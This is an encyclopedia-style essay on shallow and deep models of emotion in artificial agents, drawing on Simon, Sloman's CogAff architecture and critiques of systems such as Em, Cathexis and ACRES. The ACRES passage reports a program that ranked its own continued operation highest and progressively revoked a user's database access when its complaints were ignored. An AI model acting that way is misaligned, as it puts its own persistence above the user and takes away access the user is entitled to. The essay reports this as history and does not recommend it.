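# Shallow and deep models of emotion in artificial agents

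## Where the question comes from

Shallow and deep models are two ways of giving an artificial agent something like emotion, or of using a program to explain emotion in people. In a shallow model, a programmer writes in a state with a name such as "sadness" and adds simple rules that connect it to inputs and behaviour. In a deep model, emotional states are supposed to arise, without being written in, from the interaction of many mechanisms in a whole agent, each of which does some other job. The contrast is mainly associated with Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who took up artificial intelligence, and the group he led at the University of Birmingham.

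Suppose two robots work in a warehouse, each with a partner machine, and a fire destroys both partners. Afterwards, both robots work slowly, make mistakes and keep going back to where their partners used to stand. Robot A has a variable called "sad". News of the loss sets the variable high, and rules that read it slow the robot down and send it to the old spot. Robot B has no such variable. Over several years, it has built up goals of helping its partner, plans that need two machines, and a habit of checking where the partner is. After the fire, these keep producing new goals, each of which pulls the robot's planning away from its current job. Robot B also has a mechanism for steering its planning back to work, but the effect never lasts.

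Is robot B grieving, or does it only have a scheduling fault that looks like grief? And would it have got into this state even if none of its designers had thought about emotion? These questions are separate, because someone could accept that the state arises unplanned and still deny that it is grief, or call it grief and suspect that the designers put it there without noticing.

### Four terms

In this field, an architecture is the set of parts in an information-processing system, what each part does, and how information and control pass between them. Robots A and B behave alike but have different architectures. The parts need not be hardware. For example, it can be true that a chess program is considering sacrificing a bishop, although nobody would find a bishop or a sacrifice among the computer's transistors. A system described by what its software processes do is called a virtual machine.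 Sloman and his colleagues place motives and emotions at this level, in both people and robots.

Affect is a much broader category than emotion, since it also includes desires, preferences, moods and attitudes. A lasting preference for tea over coffee is an affective state but not an emotion. A robot can therefore have many affective states, in the sense of goals and preferences that govern what it does, whether or not it can feel emotions such as grief.

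The remaining term is functionalism, the view that a state counts as a particular kind of mental state because of what causes it and what it causes. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) apply this view to machines in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*. For them, an artificial agent "has" emotions if it has internal states whose causal roles resemble those of emotions in people. They don't claim that any existing agent feels anything. Functionalists consider causes inside the agent as well as its behaviour, so they can treat robots A and B differently even though the two act the same.

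Functionalism does not settle the case of robot B, though, because someone still has to say which causal role belongs to grief. Reisenzein and colleagues point out that psychologists have no generally accepted definition of emotion, and they trace this to the lack of a generally accepted theory. One author they cite lists at least 150 theories. If a theory specifies the role, then a precise definition has to wait for the theory and is an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false. Researchers can start work without a precise definition, for instance from a list of clear examples such as joy, sadness, fear, anger, pity and pride.

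### Simon's interrupt

The idea behind robot B goes back to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser named three features of human thought that computer programs lacked: it is part of a cumulative process of growth, it never wholly loses its connection with emotion, and it nearly always serves several motives at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that the programs of the day fell short in these ways and tried to show how to correct the last two, leaving growth to another paper. He was interested in the programs as theories of human behaviour.

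Simon assumed that the central nervous system is basically serial. He estimated that within about a tenth of a second, its processes affect only a few familiar items in memory, perhaps seven. Part of his evidence was the narrow span of human attention. He also argued that if parts of a system run in parallel and depend closely on one another, something has to coordinate them, and that coordinator will itself work serially. The obvious way to run a serial processor is with a hierarchy of routines. A program for walking to the 1400 block calls a routine for walking one block and another for crossing an intersection, and these call routines for single steps. Everything the system does then serves the program at the top, so it seems single-minded in a way that people are not.

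Much of this difference can go away without any appeal to emotion. Goals can wait in a queue, or each can have its own slot in a fixed cycle. A routine can stop when it reaches its goal, gets a good enough result, runs out of time, or has tried everything without success. One goal can also have many conditions. Simon's example is a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by eating legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork, wearing a dinner jacket.

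But a queue is safe only under two conditions. The goals must take up little of the available time on average, and each must arise well before it becomes a matter of survival. Hunger usually gives enough warning, but a flying stone does not, so Simon added an interrupt system for such cases. It needs a process that monitors more or less continuously while the main program runs, and it must be able to set that program aside, permanently or until the emergency is over, and start a different one. Simon listed three sources of interruption: sudden events in the surroundings, bodily needs that have passed a threshold, and associations in memory, as when a thought sets off anxiety.

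Simon then identified this mechanism with emotion. An interrupting stimulus replaces the current goals, and it often also arouses the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and other functions. Simon supposed that this arousal produces the feelings people report, but said he would largely ignore both the arousal and the feelings. His theory is about how emotion affects the control of thought and action.

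On this account, most emotion is useful. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and goes through a long, well-organised routine. Emotion becomes disruptive when the stimulus is both intense and persistent, because the stimulus then keeps interrupting the response it set off and no organised behaviour gets under way. Simon gave this possibility one short paragraph, the closest he came to describing robot B.

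Two consequences of the theory fit common experience fairly well. Emotion should fade with practice, as it does for a cyclist who at first keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road and later manages both. Dealing with other people should be especially emotional, because they are the most active and least predictable part of a person's surroundings and matter most to what happens next. Simon conceded that the theory makes no definite prediction about whether social life becomes more or less emotional as a person grows up, since people learn new cues that interrupt them and also learn to anticipate those cues.

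The interrupt seems both too narrow and too broad as an account of what an emotion is. Simon acknowledged in a footnote that it probably does not cover intense emotion in response to music, where the arousal does not come from an interruption. He also cited EPAM, a program that modelled rote learning, as already having a simple interrupt, because it could stop learning one syllable when the apparatus presented the next. But hardly anyone would say that EPAM had an emotion at that moment. If robot B has an emotion, it must be because of something more than the ability to switch tasks.

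### From the interrupt to the whole mind

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) placed Simon's theory among the "conflict theories", in which emotions arise as disturbances when goals interrupt or clash with one another. They also included John Dewey's earlier theory and a 1981 conference paper by Sloman and Monica Croucher.

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, focused less on the interruption than on the motives behind it. A motive is an internal state that specifies something the agent tends to bring about, keep or prevent. When events fulfil or violate one motive, or the agent imagines that they do, this can disturb processes that other motives have started. A theory of emotion therefore needs a theory of motives and the processes they produce, which led Sloman and Croucher to consider the architecture of the whole mind. EPAM is not a candidate under this account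 because it had no competing concerns that switching from one syllable to the next could disturb.

In Simon's theory, emotion is a mechanism with a purpose, and an engineer who wanted a robot to survive would include it deliberately. Sloman and Croucher instead expected emotional states to arise as a by-product of mechanisms included for other reasons. In *Emotions*, a short message to an internet discussion group on artificial intelligence, Sloman (1990) credited Simon with the key idea. Sloman restated it as the claim that an agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a complex and largely unpredictable world, needs mechanisms that can incidentally produce emotional states.

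In the same message Sloman distinguished having an emotion from feeling it, which requires additional machinery for the agent to monitor itself. The full human range, including nausea and being startled, would require a humanlike body or a simulation of its feedback. But he thought that an intelligence with almost no body could, with the right architecture, be excited at the prospect of a deep mathematical discovery and sorrowful when the attempt failed. This is a much stronger claim than any in Simon's paper, and in the message Sloman supported it only by appealing to architecture.

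The Cognition and Affect project, which began in 1991, turned the argument into a research programme. Sloman started it at Birmingham with the psychologist Glyn Humphreys, according to *Deep thinking at the Cognition and Affect Project*, an outside overview. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) describes the project's purpose as understanding what an autonomous agent has to be able to do, and what range of minds, actual or possible, could do it.

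In an early report from the project, *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) started with an idea from Simon and the 1981 paper, that an agent has several independent motives and limited means of dealing with them. They added an account of how such an agent processes a single motive. The agent may never consider the motive at all. If it does, it may have to judge how important the motive is, how soon it will be too late to act, what the drawbacks of acting would be, and whether those drawbacks are smaller now than usual. It also has to decide which of these questions to think about first, since thinking uses up time needed for action. This account extended Simon's queue and interrupt into the beginnings of a specification that someone could program, and Beaudoin was already working on the program.

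*Perturbance*, a set of slides by Beaudoin, Hudlicka and Hyniewska (2017), covers the later history. In 1992, the researchers introduced the word "perturbance" for a loss of control in which insistent motives keep disrupting deliberation. They were responding to the objection that the states they described "are not emotions", and the new word let them study the state without first settling what counts as an emotion. Work between 1995 and 2008 included several doctoral theses, software for building agents, and research on attachment. According to the slides, other researchers virtually ignored the concept from 2010 on. Its defenders blame the difficulty of the method and the small number of people who use it. They may be right, though one would expect defenders to favor explanations that don't fault the concept itself.

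### The design-based method

In this method, the researcher asks what kind of world the agent has to cope with, writes down what it must be able to do there, explores several designs that might do it, and builds some of them as working programs. The researcher checks each stage against the one before, then repeats the process. Beaudoin and colleagues warn against hurrying to predictions, because the first task is to explain how an agent could have these abilities at all.

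The 1991 proposal is set in a nursery where robot babies move about and can fall into ditches, run down their batteries, fall ill or injure one another. A single robot nursemaid looks after them, and simple helpers report more problems than she can handle. Beaudoin and Sloman deduced that she must keep watch while she plans and acts, and needs a quick, fallible way to stop minor problems from interrupting her work on major ones. Their requirements don't mention emotion. Once a design exists, the researcher can ask what states it allows, including states nobody wanted, such as trouble with one baby constantly interrupting every plan for the others.

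Such a design can show that a certain set of mechanisms is enough to produce a certain state, but people may reach a similar state by other means. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) used an architecture of this kind to interpret human grief. They said they were not claiming that it was part of the causal structure of the human mind, and presented it as an early step in a search for a more general architecture.

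Most psychologists who study emotion instead measure things in people and look for correlations. Beaudoin and colleagues return to the example of research on "repetitive thought", a term that covers worry, rumination and the like. The psychologist Edward Watkins recommended the term partly because it isn't tied to a theory, and because repetitive thought correlates well with measures of worry and rumination. Beaudoin and colleagues object that such a correlation doesn't explain what makes a thought come back when the person is trying to think about something else. They propose testing any theory of emotion by asking whether someone could use it to design a working system that explains the behaviour. If not, they hold, the theory is incomplete or wrong. This test is harsh, but psychologists' theories do tend to fail it. Reisenzein and colleagues, who come from psychology as well as computer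 science, also found that most existing theories of emotion are too imprecise or incomplete to program directly.

The Birmingham researchers saw a use for data, but they wanted experiments that start from a theory of the whole agent, and they thought the balance between theory and data had gone badly wrong. The 2017 slides give the share of purely empirical papers on repetitive thought as 99%, followed by two question marks.

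Researchers taking a different approach ask people to rate or sort words such as "sad", "angry" and "proud". They then use factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions to account for the answers. This captures some of how speakers use the words. Beaudoin and colleagues think that conceptual analysis, the philosophical examination of what a concept involves and what else it might have been, should come first. They compare this to Einstein's work on relativity, which involved examining the concepts of space and time and, they say, could not have produced the theory through factor analysis.

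The difference matters for robot B. People learned the word "grief" from other people, in whom the wandering attention, the bodily upset and the felt pain normally occur together. A survey of how people use the word would therefore be little help with a case in which only some of these are present. A designer can build an agent with the wandering attention but not the bodily upset, then add self-monitoring or simulated bodily feedback and see what each addition changes.

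## What makes a model of emotion shallow or deep

In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) considers a model like robot A shallow insofar as its inputs and outputs are related in a fairly simple way. Its programmer works out when people usually become angry or frightened and what they usually do next, then writes a component that tests for those conditions and produces that behaviour.

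He gave no equally compact definition of a deep model, but he complained that shallow ones fail to separate emotions that come from different kinds of mechanism within an architecture. A shallow model would represent being startled by a bang and being humiliated by a mistake in a public lecture as just two variables. In a deep model, the two would differ because they involved different parts of the agent, and one could tell from a description of those parts whether a given agent was capable of either.

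### The comparison with salt

Sloman compares this with two ways of defining salt. The first is by its appearance and how it behaves in various tests. The second is by its place in a theory of the structure of matter, which refers to particles that are hard to observe. Potassium chloride shows why chemists prefer the second. It also forms white crystals that dissolve in water and taste salty, and shops sell it as a salt substitute, but it contains no sodium. Someone who knows the atomic theory can explain what the two substances have in common, predict where they will differ, and work out what other compounds are possible.

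In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) hoped that a theory of architectures would eventually yield a systematic overview of possible minds, something like the periodic table but much more complex. One test of such a theory would be how many distinct kinds of fear it could account for. He also noted that the analogy with chemistry is limited, because all oxides contain oxygen, but fear in an insect, a rabbit and a person may have no mechanism in common. These fears may share only a very general description, that something in the animal detects a need to avoid harm.

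"Fear" may therefore be more like "poison" than "salt", since poisons have similar effects but very different compositions. In that case, we could learn from an agent's architecture which kind of fear it could have, but the architecture alone would not rule out calling a simpler agent's state fear. The comparison with chemistry also makes theories of mind seem better supported than they are, because chemists have a great deal of independent evidence for atoms. Sloman expected his own theory to remain conjectural for some time.

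Depth is easy to confuse with breadth, which is the variety of things an agent can do or of cases it can cope with. In 1988, the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published a long catalogue of emotion types. A programmer could write one rule for each type and get a broad but shallow model. Sloman blurs the difference a little by counting a theory's ability to explain a wide range of phenomena as a kind of depth. He seems to mean that one kind of theory should cover infants, people with brain damage and other animals as well as healthy adults, and explain their different states by their different architectures. A program with a separate rule for each emotion type would not provide that kind of explanation.

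Complexity isn't enough to make a model deep either, because a complex model can consist of ten thousand unrelated rules. Resemblance to the brain isn't enough either. In *Agents with or without Emotions?*, Scheutz (2002) considers a robot in which one unit of a simple neural network stands for disappointment and excites another that stands for sadness. This is still one labelled state switching on another. Sloman wants a theory of the human mind to describe something that could have evolved and that neurons could run, but this requirement applies to explanations of people, and a robot could have a deep architecture without meeting it.

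Calling a model deep does not imply that it feels anything. Sloman notes that people disagree about whether an emotion has to be experienced, since someone can be infatuated without being aware of it, even when friends notice.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

The example stipulates that robots A and B behave alike, but Sloman argues that such pairs are always possible. In principle, infinitely many architectures could produce any given lifetime of behaviour, and some of them would have no intelligible organisation. Observing an agent's behaviour alone therefore cannot determine which architecture it has.

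Infinitely many control systems could produce the same behavior. Suppose a robot receives one of ten possible inputs at each step and runs for a hundred steps. A programmer could in principle replace its control system with a table that lists every possible history of inputs and the output the original robot would have produced for each. The table would need 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰⁰ entries, a little over 10¹⁰⁰. It would match the original in every situation that could arise during the run, although it would contain no goals and do no planning. The programmer could then create infinitely many alternatives by adding parts that don't affect the output.

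Nobody could build this table, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Sloman makes a similar point about purely reactive systems, which have only triggered responses. He accepts that one could in principle do everything a person does, but thinks the physical universe probably has too little time to evolve it and too little room for the brain to store it. Limits on time and memory therefore rule out many of the rivals, but still leave more than one. To rule out more of them in the case of people, Sloman would use evidence from evolutionary history, brain damage and AI research on what different designs can do. He would also use introspection, such as his own knowledge that he compared ways of travelling to a conference before buying the tickets.

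Looking inside a system does not always make its design easier to work out. Sloman compares the task to recovering the design of a large old program from its compiled code. With a brain, it is not even clear whether neurons or molecules do most of the information processing. A hand-programmed agent is much easier to understand, because anyone with the source code can read how it works.

Two more warehouse robots, C and D, detect a loud hiss behind a rack. Both leave by the east door, along the same route and at the same speed. Robot C has one rule that sets a variable called "fear" high during a loud hiss, and another that drives it to the east door while the variable is high. Robot D has a map, a store of facts about the building, and a planner. It classifies the hiss as a gas leak, calculates that the gas would damage its sensors and prevent it from finishing its deliveries, compares the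 exits, and picks the east door because it is nearest. Sloman draws the same contrast between an automatic escape reaction and one that looks the same but comes from a system that understands what the threat implies.

Suppose that on the way to the door, both robots receive a message that the hiss is only a lorry releasing its air brakes. Robot D deletes the gas leak from its record of the situation, no longer has a reason to leave, and goes back to work. Robot C keeps going until the hiss stops, because neither of its rules involves messages. Suppose instead that the east door is locked. Robot D replans and leaves by the west door, while robot C drives up to the locked door and stays there.

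Robot C's programmer could add a rule for each of these cases to make the two robots behave alike again. The next test might be a message from a sender who has often been wrong, which would need another rule. Sloman points out that evolution or training can make a system that doesn't deliberate behave like one that does, but the system then needs far more storage for special cases. Changing the circumstances therefore gives good evidence about a design but not proof, because the impossible table would pass every such test. Making changes inside the agent helps more. An engineer who deletes robot D's stored fact about gas and sensors can predict that the robot will stay where it is, whereas robot C has no such fact to delete.

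None of this makes robot D afraid. It may be leaving as calmly as a passenger who gets off a train at the right station. In a deep model of fear, the expected damage might also interrupt other planning that the robot was trying to finish, but robot D as described has no parts that would allow this.

### Wishful labels

If a model's design determines whether it is shallow or deep, the names programmers give to its parts should make no difference. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that such names, which he called "wishful mnemonics", misled researchers. According to Paine's blog post *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2009), which shares its title with McDermott's paper, he admitted to having made the mistakes he ridiculed. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*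 (2021) quotes McDermott's advice to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether the researcher can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

If we rename robot A's variable "G0034", we are left with a number that goes up after the loss of a partner, slows the robot down and sends it to a certain place. Few people who read only that description would think of sadness. But McDermott's other example of a misleading name was "GOAL", and robot B's designers talk about goals and plans all the time, so his complaint can apply to them even if they never use the word "sad". They have to show that what they call a goal functions as one, for instance that it makes the robot search for ways to achieve it and persists after an interruption. This is probably easier than showing that a variable functions as sadness, because people agree more about what goals do.

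Even when meant as shorthand, such words can mislead the public and influence what experts believe about their own systems without the experts noticing. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* gives the example of a researcher on AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, who said that AlphaGo only "thought it would win" towards the end of a match. He presumably knew that the program had no humanlike idea of winning.

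Scheutz, who had worked with Sloman, turned the complaint into a list of demands. Anyone who says that an agent has a certain emotion should explain:

- what kind of state it is
- why it deserves that name
- how it differs from other states with the same name
- how the program implements it
- why that implementation really does implement a state of that kind.

He thought researchers on emotional agents rarely did this. They tended to cite a few well-known books on psychology and neuroscience, then spend little or no time arguing that their systems had the property in question.

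Disappointment illustrates what a model of emotion can leave out. Scheutz suggests that the concept applies to agents that can imagine future situations, judge how likely or desirable they are, and compare them with what actually happens. A programmer might instead take the generalization that disappointment leads to sadness and write a program with two states and a transition from one to the other. This program reproduces the generalization but omits the processes that make it true of people. A person's disappointment tends to be milder if they never expected much, but the program can't reproduce this effect because it has no expectations.

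Scheutz's last demand is very hard to meet while psychologists disagree about what emotions are. Taken strictly, it would probably disqualify robot B as well as robot A. It seems more reasonable to require that designers state their theory clearly enough for others to dispute it.

### Four systems

In the early 1990s, the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University was developing characters for interactive fiction. *Broad Agents*, by Bates, Loyall and Reilly, says the project's agents should have "broad, though perhaps shallow" capabilities. Their design has separate components for goal-directed action, language and emotion. The emotion component, Em, derives emotions from what is happening to the character's goals. A character may become grateful when someone helps it achieve a goal that would otherwise have been hard to achieve, or afraid when it judges that an important goal is likely to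 fail. The emotion can then change how the character speaks, including its choice of words.

This is much more elaborate than robot A, since the same event can produce gratitude in one character and nothing in another. But the designers still decided in advance which situations count as gratitude and built a component to represent it. Reilly was open about this in a passage of his dissertation that Scheutz quotes, saying he chose "an explicit emotion system to give artists more direct control" over their characters' emotions. Scheutz objects that Reilly set aside the psychological theories he had just summarised, yet still claimed in effect that the characters had emotions.

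Scheutz also criticises Cynthia Breazeal's work on a robot that used facial expressions to interact with people. He quotes her 1998 paper as saying that the robot "has several emotion processes" and that various theories of human emotion had strongly inspired its "emotion subsystem". As he points out, this doesn't tell a reader how closely the robot follows any of those theories, though Breazeal did put "emotions" and "drives" in quotation marks in her title. A separate emotion subsystem fits Sloman's description of a shallow model, but it could still interact with the rest of the robot in complicated ways. The sentences Scheutz quotes show that an argument is missing, but they don't establish how simple the mechanism is.

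In *Cathexis*, Velásquez (1996) tried to fix several weaknesses of earlier models. Most of them did not properly account for time, and theorists had focused on thoughts as the cause of emotion. *The ebb and flow of affective life*, a companion page to the outside overview of the Birmingham project, describes Cathexis as having about six families of emotion, such as anger and fear, and nine drives, such as hunger and curiosity. Its emotions can have neural, sensorimotor, motivational or cognitive triggers. An active emotion's intensity falls according to a set function unless something keeps stimulating it. Velásquez tried the model on Simon, a simulated toddler with different facial expressions for different emotions.

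The gradual fading makes Cathexis more lifelike than a variable that switches off, but the programmer builds it in as a property of the emotion. Robot B's preoccupation would fade only as its old goals and habits weakened, so how long it lasted would depend on how much of its life Robot B had organised around its partner. Scheutz has a different objection, which is that Velásquez drew on several theorists' ideas in a later paper on Cathexis, and Scheutz wanted an argument that the chosen parts were compatible.

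The fourth system, ACRES, is the most instructive, because people close to it examined its failings in detail. ACRES was a program for querying a database, and it implemented a theory by the psychologist Nico Frijda, who later analysed the program with Moffat and Phaf in *Analysis of a model of emotions*. The program had a ranked list of concerns. Staying in operation came first, then prompt, accurate and varied typing by the user, then answering queries and switching the debugging output on or off. If the user ignored its complaints, it gradually took away his access to the database. In one session, the user kept repeating the same debugging command, sometimes after a pause, and then asked for its last emotion. ACRES reported self-hatred at 89%, anger at 88% and disgust at 79%.

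A monitor in ACRES names the emotions after they have arisen, so the program is not just a set of rules that read a variable called "anger". It is still shallow, because when an event matches a concern, the concern sends a fixed reaction to the planner, which always finds the same short plan in the same situation. Slow typing, for example, always produces the same complaint.

Moffat and colleagues traced the program's odder behaviour to its design. It could be "angry" one minute and "happy" the next, partly because it had almost no memory. It could praise the user for typing quickly and scold him for being boring at almost the same time. They blamed this on the planner, which ran as a sealed subroutine, so the program could not check a plan against its other concerns until the plan was finished. They also found that only an arbitrary threshold for importance separated the top four concerns,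 which the program treated as emotional, from the other two, which it treated as unemotional.

These findings are more convincing than the list of thirteen requirements that Moffat and colleagues also used to judge ACRES. They acknowledged that they wrote the list after the program existed, and ACRES met most of it. They also counted it as a success that the program's outbursts felt plausible and seemed to make users type faster. The outbursts illustrate Sloman's point about behaviour, since they looked much less impressive once someone had read the source code.

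### What shallow models are good for

Bates and colleagues would not have minded their characters being called shallow, because they wanted users to "project depth into the agents". They hoped to exploit the "Eliza effect", in which people see understanding and emotion in a program as long as it does nothing to spoil the illusion. They remarked that a quiet character may appear wise. A deep model could even be worse for fiction, because an author who needs a character to be jealous in the third scene can't wait for jealousy to emerge. This helps to explain why Reilly wanted artists to have direct control.

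Sloman thinks shallow models are fine for entertainment, teaching, or modelling some limited aspect of posture or facial expression, as long as their makers are clear about the purpose. Students learned programming by extending one of his own, in which simulated robots could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy. He also thinks that building inadequate models and exploring their limits is often essential for learning how to design better ones. But a shallow model that succeeds as entertainment may not even be a step towards a plausible model of human emotion.

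The defence works better for Em than for the more ambitious projects. Velásquez mentioned entertainment too, but he also hoped that building emotional agents would help us understand what emotions are and what they do in human thought. Moffat and colleagues wanted ACRES to serve the purpose that experiments serve in other sciences. A model built for these purposes has to get the causes right as well as the behaviour.

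### A matter of degree

Sloman's definition has no cut-off between shallow and deep, because the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs can be more or less simple. He later discussed a similar problem with the word "deliberative". Some researchers applied it to any mechanism that compares two actions and selects one, even a neural network in which the strongest signal wins. He had been using it only for systems that can construct and compare plans of several steps. He didn't think any boundary was correct, but people who overlook the intermediate cases draw it in different places and misunderstand each other.

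A useful test of depth seems to be whether each part of the model would still be needed in a robot whose designer had no interest in emotion. Robot B passes because it needs its goals and its planner for ordinary work. Asking instead whether somebody built a part to be the emotion also separates robot A from robot B, but that test is easier to defeat. Robot A's programmer could delete the variable and spread its work over twenty rules, none of which mentions sadness. No single part would then be the emotion, but the model would be no deeper, since a designer with no interest in emotion would not need the rules. Depth can also be a matter of degree, because a designer may include some parts for their ordinary use and others for their emotional effects.

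Moffat and colleagues' proposed repairs to ACRES do well on this test. The repairs would give it a memory of its recent goals, so that it could tell whether its actions were working. They would also open the planner to all of its concerns and add the ability to predict events and judge how long there is to think. Moffat and colleagues argued that these changes would benefit autonomous agents in general, whether or not anyone wanted them to be emotional. The changes would also provide a better way to distinguish emotion from ordinary motivation than an arbitrary threshold. On their proposal, a hungry animal that finds food in its usual way is only motivated. If the usual way fails, or the animal expects it to fail, the problem starts to demand much more of its effort and attention, and the animal becomes emotional.

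## The architecture that is meant to produce emotions

If the emotions an agent can have depend on its parts, we need a way to describe those parts. The Birmingham group used CogAff, a schema named after the Cognition and Affect project. It lists kinds of components an agent might have, but leaves open which ones a particular agent has and how they connect.

### Nine boxes and an alarm

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had divided intelligent systems into three "towers", for perception, central processing and action. Sloman created the schema by dividing all three towers horizontally into layers, which he thought had evolved at different times.

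In the reactive layer, which he took to be the oldest, whatever the agent detects immediately triggers a response. The deliberative layer can represent situations that don't exist, so the agent can consider several actions and work out what each would lead to. This requires a long-term store of general knowledge and a short-term memory that the agent can reuse for one possibility after another. The meta-management layer, which Beaudoin named, monitors, evaluates and partly controls what goes on inside the agent. A person uses it when she notices that she has gone over the same argument three times and should stop.

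Three towers and three layers make nine boxes. The table fills them in for a mountain guide leading a group below a cliff when a rock breaks loose.

| | Perception | Central processing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-management | A client's face looks contemptuous | She notices that she keeps replaying her mistake and tries to stop | She keeps her shame out of her voice |
| Deliberative | The slope looks unstable | She considers whether more rocks could fall and compares two ways out | She leads the group to an overhang |
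| Reactive | A dark shape quickly gets bigger | The shape triggers an escape response | She jumps aside |

Perception has layers because different central processes need different information. Seeing a bridge as "rickety" or an ornament as "fragile" helps with planning, because these descriptions concern what might happen, but reflexes don't need them. Seeing contempt in a face requires concepts of other people's mental states.

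An alarm system runs across all nine boxes. It receives signals from every part of the agent and can redirect every part at once, which is useful when events move faster than the agent can think. To be quick, it has to match patterns instead of reasoning, so Sloman calls it "stupid" and expects it to make mistakes. The guide might jump at the shadow of a bird, for example. Training can improve the alarm. It belongs to the reactive layer, but Sloman draws it separately because it reaches so far. His candidates for alarms in people include spinal reflexes, the brainstem and the limbic system, a group of brain structures that includes the amygdala. In 2004, Sloman added that different alarms could produce different emotions, depending on where their inputs come from and where their signals go.

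All the boxes can work at the same time, and none is in overall command. This distinguishes CogAff from some similar-looking designs, in which information passes from the senses up to a decision-maker at the top and then down to the muscles. In CogAff, the guide's planning can also change what she sees, for instance by making her search the slope for loose stones.

### A space of designs, and one guess about people

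An agent doesn't need all nine boxes. Termites build mounds with air conditioning and nursery chambers, and Sloman thinks they may do this with reactive mechanisms alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks designed robots that also fit in the bottom row, with several reactive processes running side by side. Some other animals probably also have a deliberative layer, which varies in power. CogAff is therefore a space of possible designs, though it omits many that engineers have produced and doesn't cover how a group of agents is organised.

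H-CogAff (the H stands for "human") is one point in this space, and is Sloman's conjecture about the architecture of a normal adult. It has many mechanisms in every box of the grid, and others that the grid doesn't show, including generators of new motives, a long-term memory that works by association, and an attention filter that protects slow thinking from too many interruptions. Sloman also supposes that people learn a store of "personae" from their culture and that different situations switch them on, so the same man might bully his subordinates and grovel to his boss.

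By 2004 Sloman was calling the nine boxes a "crude first-draft" and H-CogAff "clearly too simple to be taken seriously" as a model of human minds. Beaudoin, his former doctoral student, agrees in a recent essay, *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, that H-CogAff is incomplete, and adds that Sloman never engaged with empirical psychology. The claims about emotion depend on something like H-CogAff's division between reacting, deliberating and managing one's own thoughts, but not on every detail of the architecture.

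### Startle, apprehension and humiliation

Sloman took the terms "primary" and "secondary" emotion from other writers, chiefly the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, and added "tertiary". Each term corresponds to a layer.

A primary emotion needs only the reactive layer, usually with an alarm. The alarm stops the guide in mid-sentence, throws her body sideways and makes her heart race before she has recognised the falling object as a rock. She is startled, as an animal with only a reactive layer could be. Sloman's other examples are sexual arousal and being frozen with terror.

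A secondary emotion also needs the deliberative layer. Once the rock has landed, the guide can see no threat. But she works out that its fall may have loosened others and that the group will need ten minutes to get clear, so she becomes apprehensive about something that hasn't happened. She feels relief when everyone reaches the overhang because she can compare what happened with what might have happened. Both apprehension and relief require an agent to represent alternatives.

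Thinking can also trigger a bodily reaction without being disrupted. *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, 2002) reports that Sloman called this "peripheral secondary emotion". The guide's palms might sweat as she writes the accident report that evening, even though she stays focused on the writing.

Suppose a famous climber tells the other clients that their guide led them straight past a warning sign. Back at the hut, the guide has to plan the next day's route. She decides to put the remark out of her mind, but a minute later she finds herself composing a reply. Sloman classes this humiliation as a tertiary emotion, along with infatuation, grief and thrilled anticipation. His group had earlier called such states perturbances. An agent can lose control of its attention only if it had some control to begin with, so Sloman concludes that tertiary emotions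 require something like meta-management.

He calls this threefold division "somewhat superficial", partly because it ignores how emotions develop over time. Anger that passes in seconds is very different from jealousy that gradually affects more of someone's life. One could also classify emotions by the evaluations they involve, their side effects, how they subside, or whether the person is aware of them.

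Another difficulty is that a single episode can involve all three layers. The guide's humiliation may lead her to imagine losing her licence, and the thought may make her heart race. Familiar words such as "fear" don't fit neatly into the three classes either. Sloman notes that a person in the path of a wildebeest stampede can be afraid in complicated ways that a rabbit in the same place cannot. It seems best to treat the three classes as mechanisms that may take part in an emotion, since many emotions will involve more than one.

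### Needs, functions and being afraid

Knowing which layer a process occurs in isn't enough to tell whether it is emotional. The guide, for example, uses her deliberative layer to compare two routes, but she can do that calmly. *The architectural basis of affective states and processes* (Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz, 2005) offers more general definitions, intended to cover both organisms and machines.

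These definitions depend on the concepts of need and function. Roughly, a need is something a system requires to survive or to achieve something else, as a rabbit needs food and a warehouse robot needs electricity. A part or state of the system has a function if it helps meet such needs. This is true even if nobody designed it for that purpose, so the definition also applies to evolved animals.

A desire-like state has the function of getting the system to change the world, including itself, or keep it as it is. Goals, preferences, pains and moods all qualify. A belief-like state has the function of supplying information that desire-like states can use. If a low battery puts a robot into a state that drives it towards its charger, that state is desire-like, and the robot's record of the charger's location is belief-like. Sloman and colleagues identify affective states with desire-like ones.

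Their generic definition of emotion also requires an actual or potential disturbance. An organism is in an emotional state when a part whose function is to detect and respond to abnormal conditions has detected something and is now interrupting, preventing or altering other processes. The organism is also in an emotional state if, after detecting something, that part is disposed to do this but a filter or a system of priorities is holding it back. This second case allows for long-lasting emotions. A man absorbed in a football match can still be jealous, because the jealous thoughts will return when the match gets dull.

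These definitions give three conditions for fear. The agent has a belief-like state representing that something harmful may happen. It also has a desire-like state directed at avoiding or preventing the harm. Finally, detecting the threat disturbs, or is disposed to disturb, what the agent would otherwise be doing. Robot D, which calmly left the warehouse to avoid the gas, met the first two conditions but not the third.

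In a simple animal, one signal might serve as both the belief and the desire. In the guide, the two are separate, and the disturbance doesn't always accompany them. A week later, she may be convinced that a slope is safe and still be unable to keep her mind on the map while crossing it. The analysis handles this case less well, because the alarm seems to be reacting to a danger that she doesn't believe in. One could say that the alarm has a belief-like state of its own, but that would make "belief-like" a very weak term.

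### Concepts that presuppose parts

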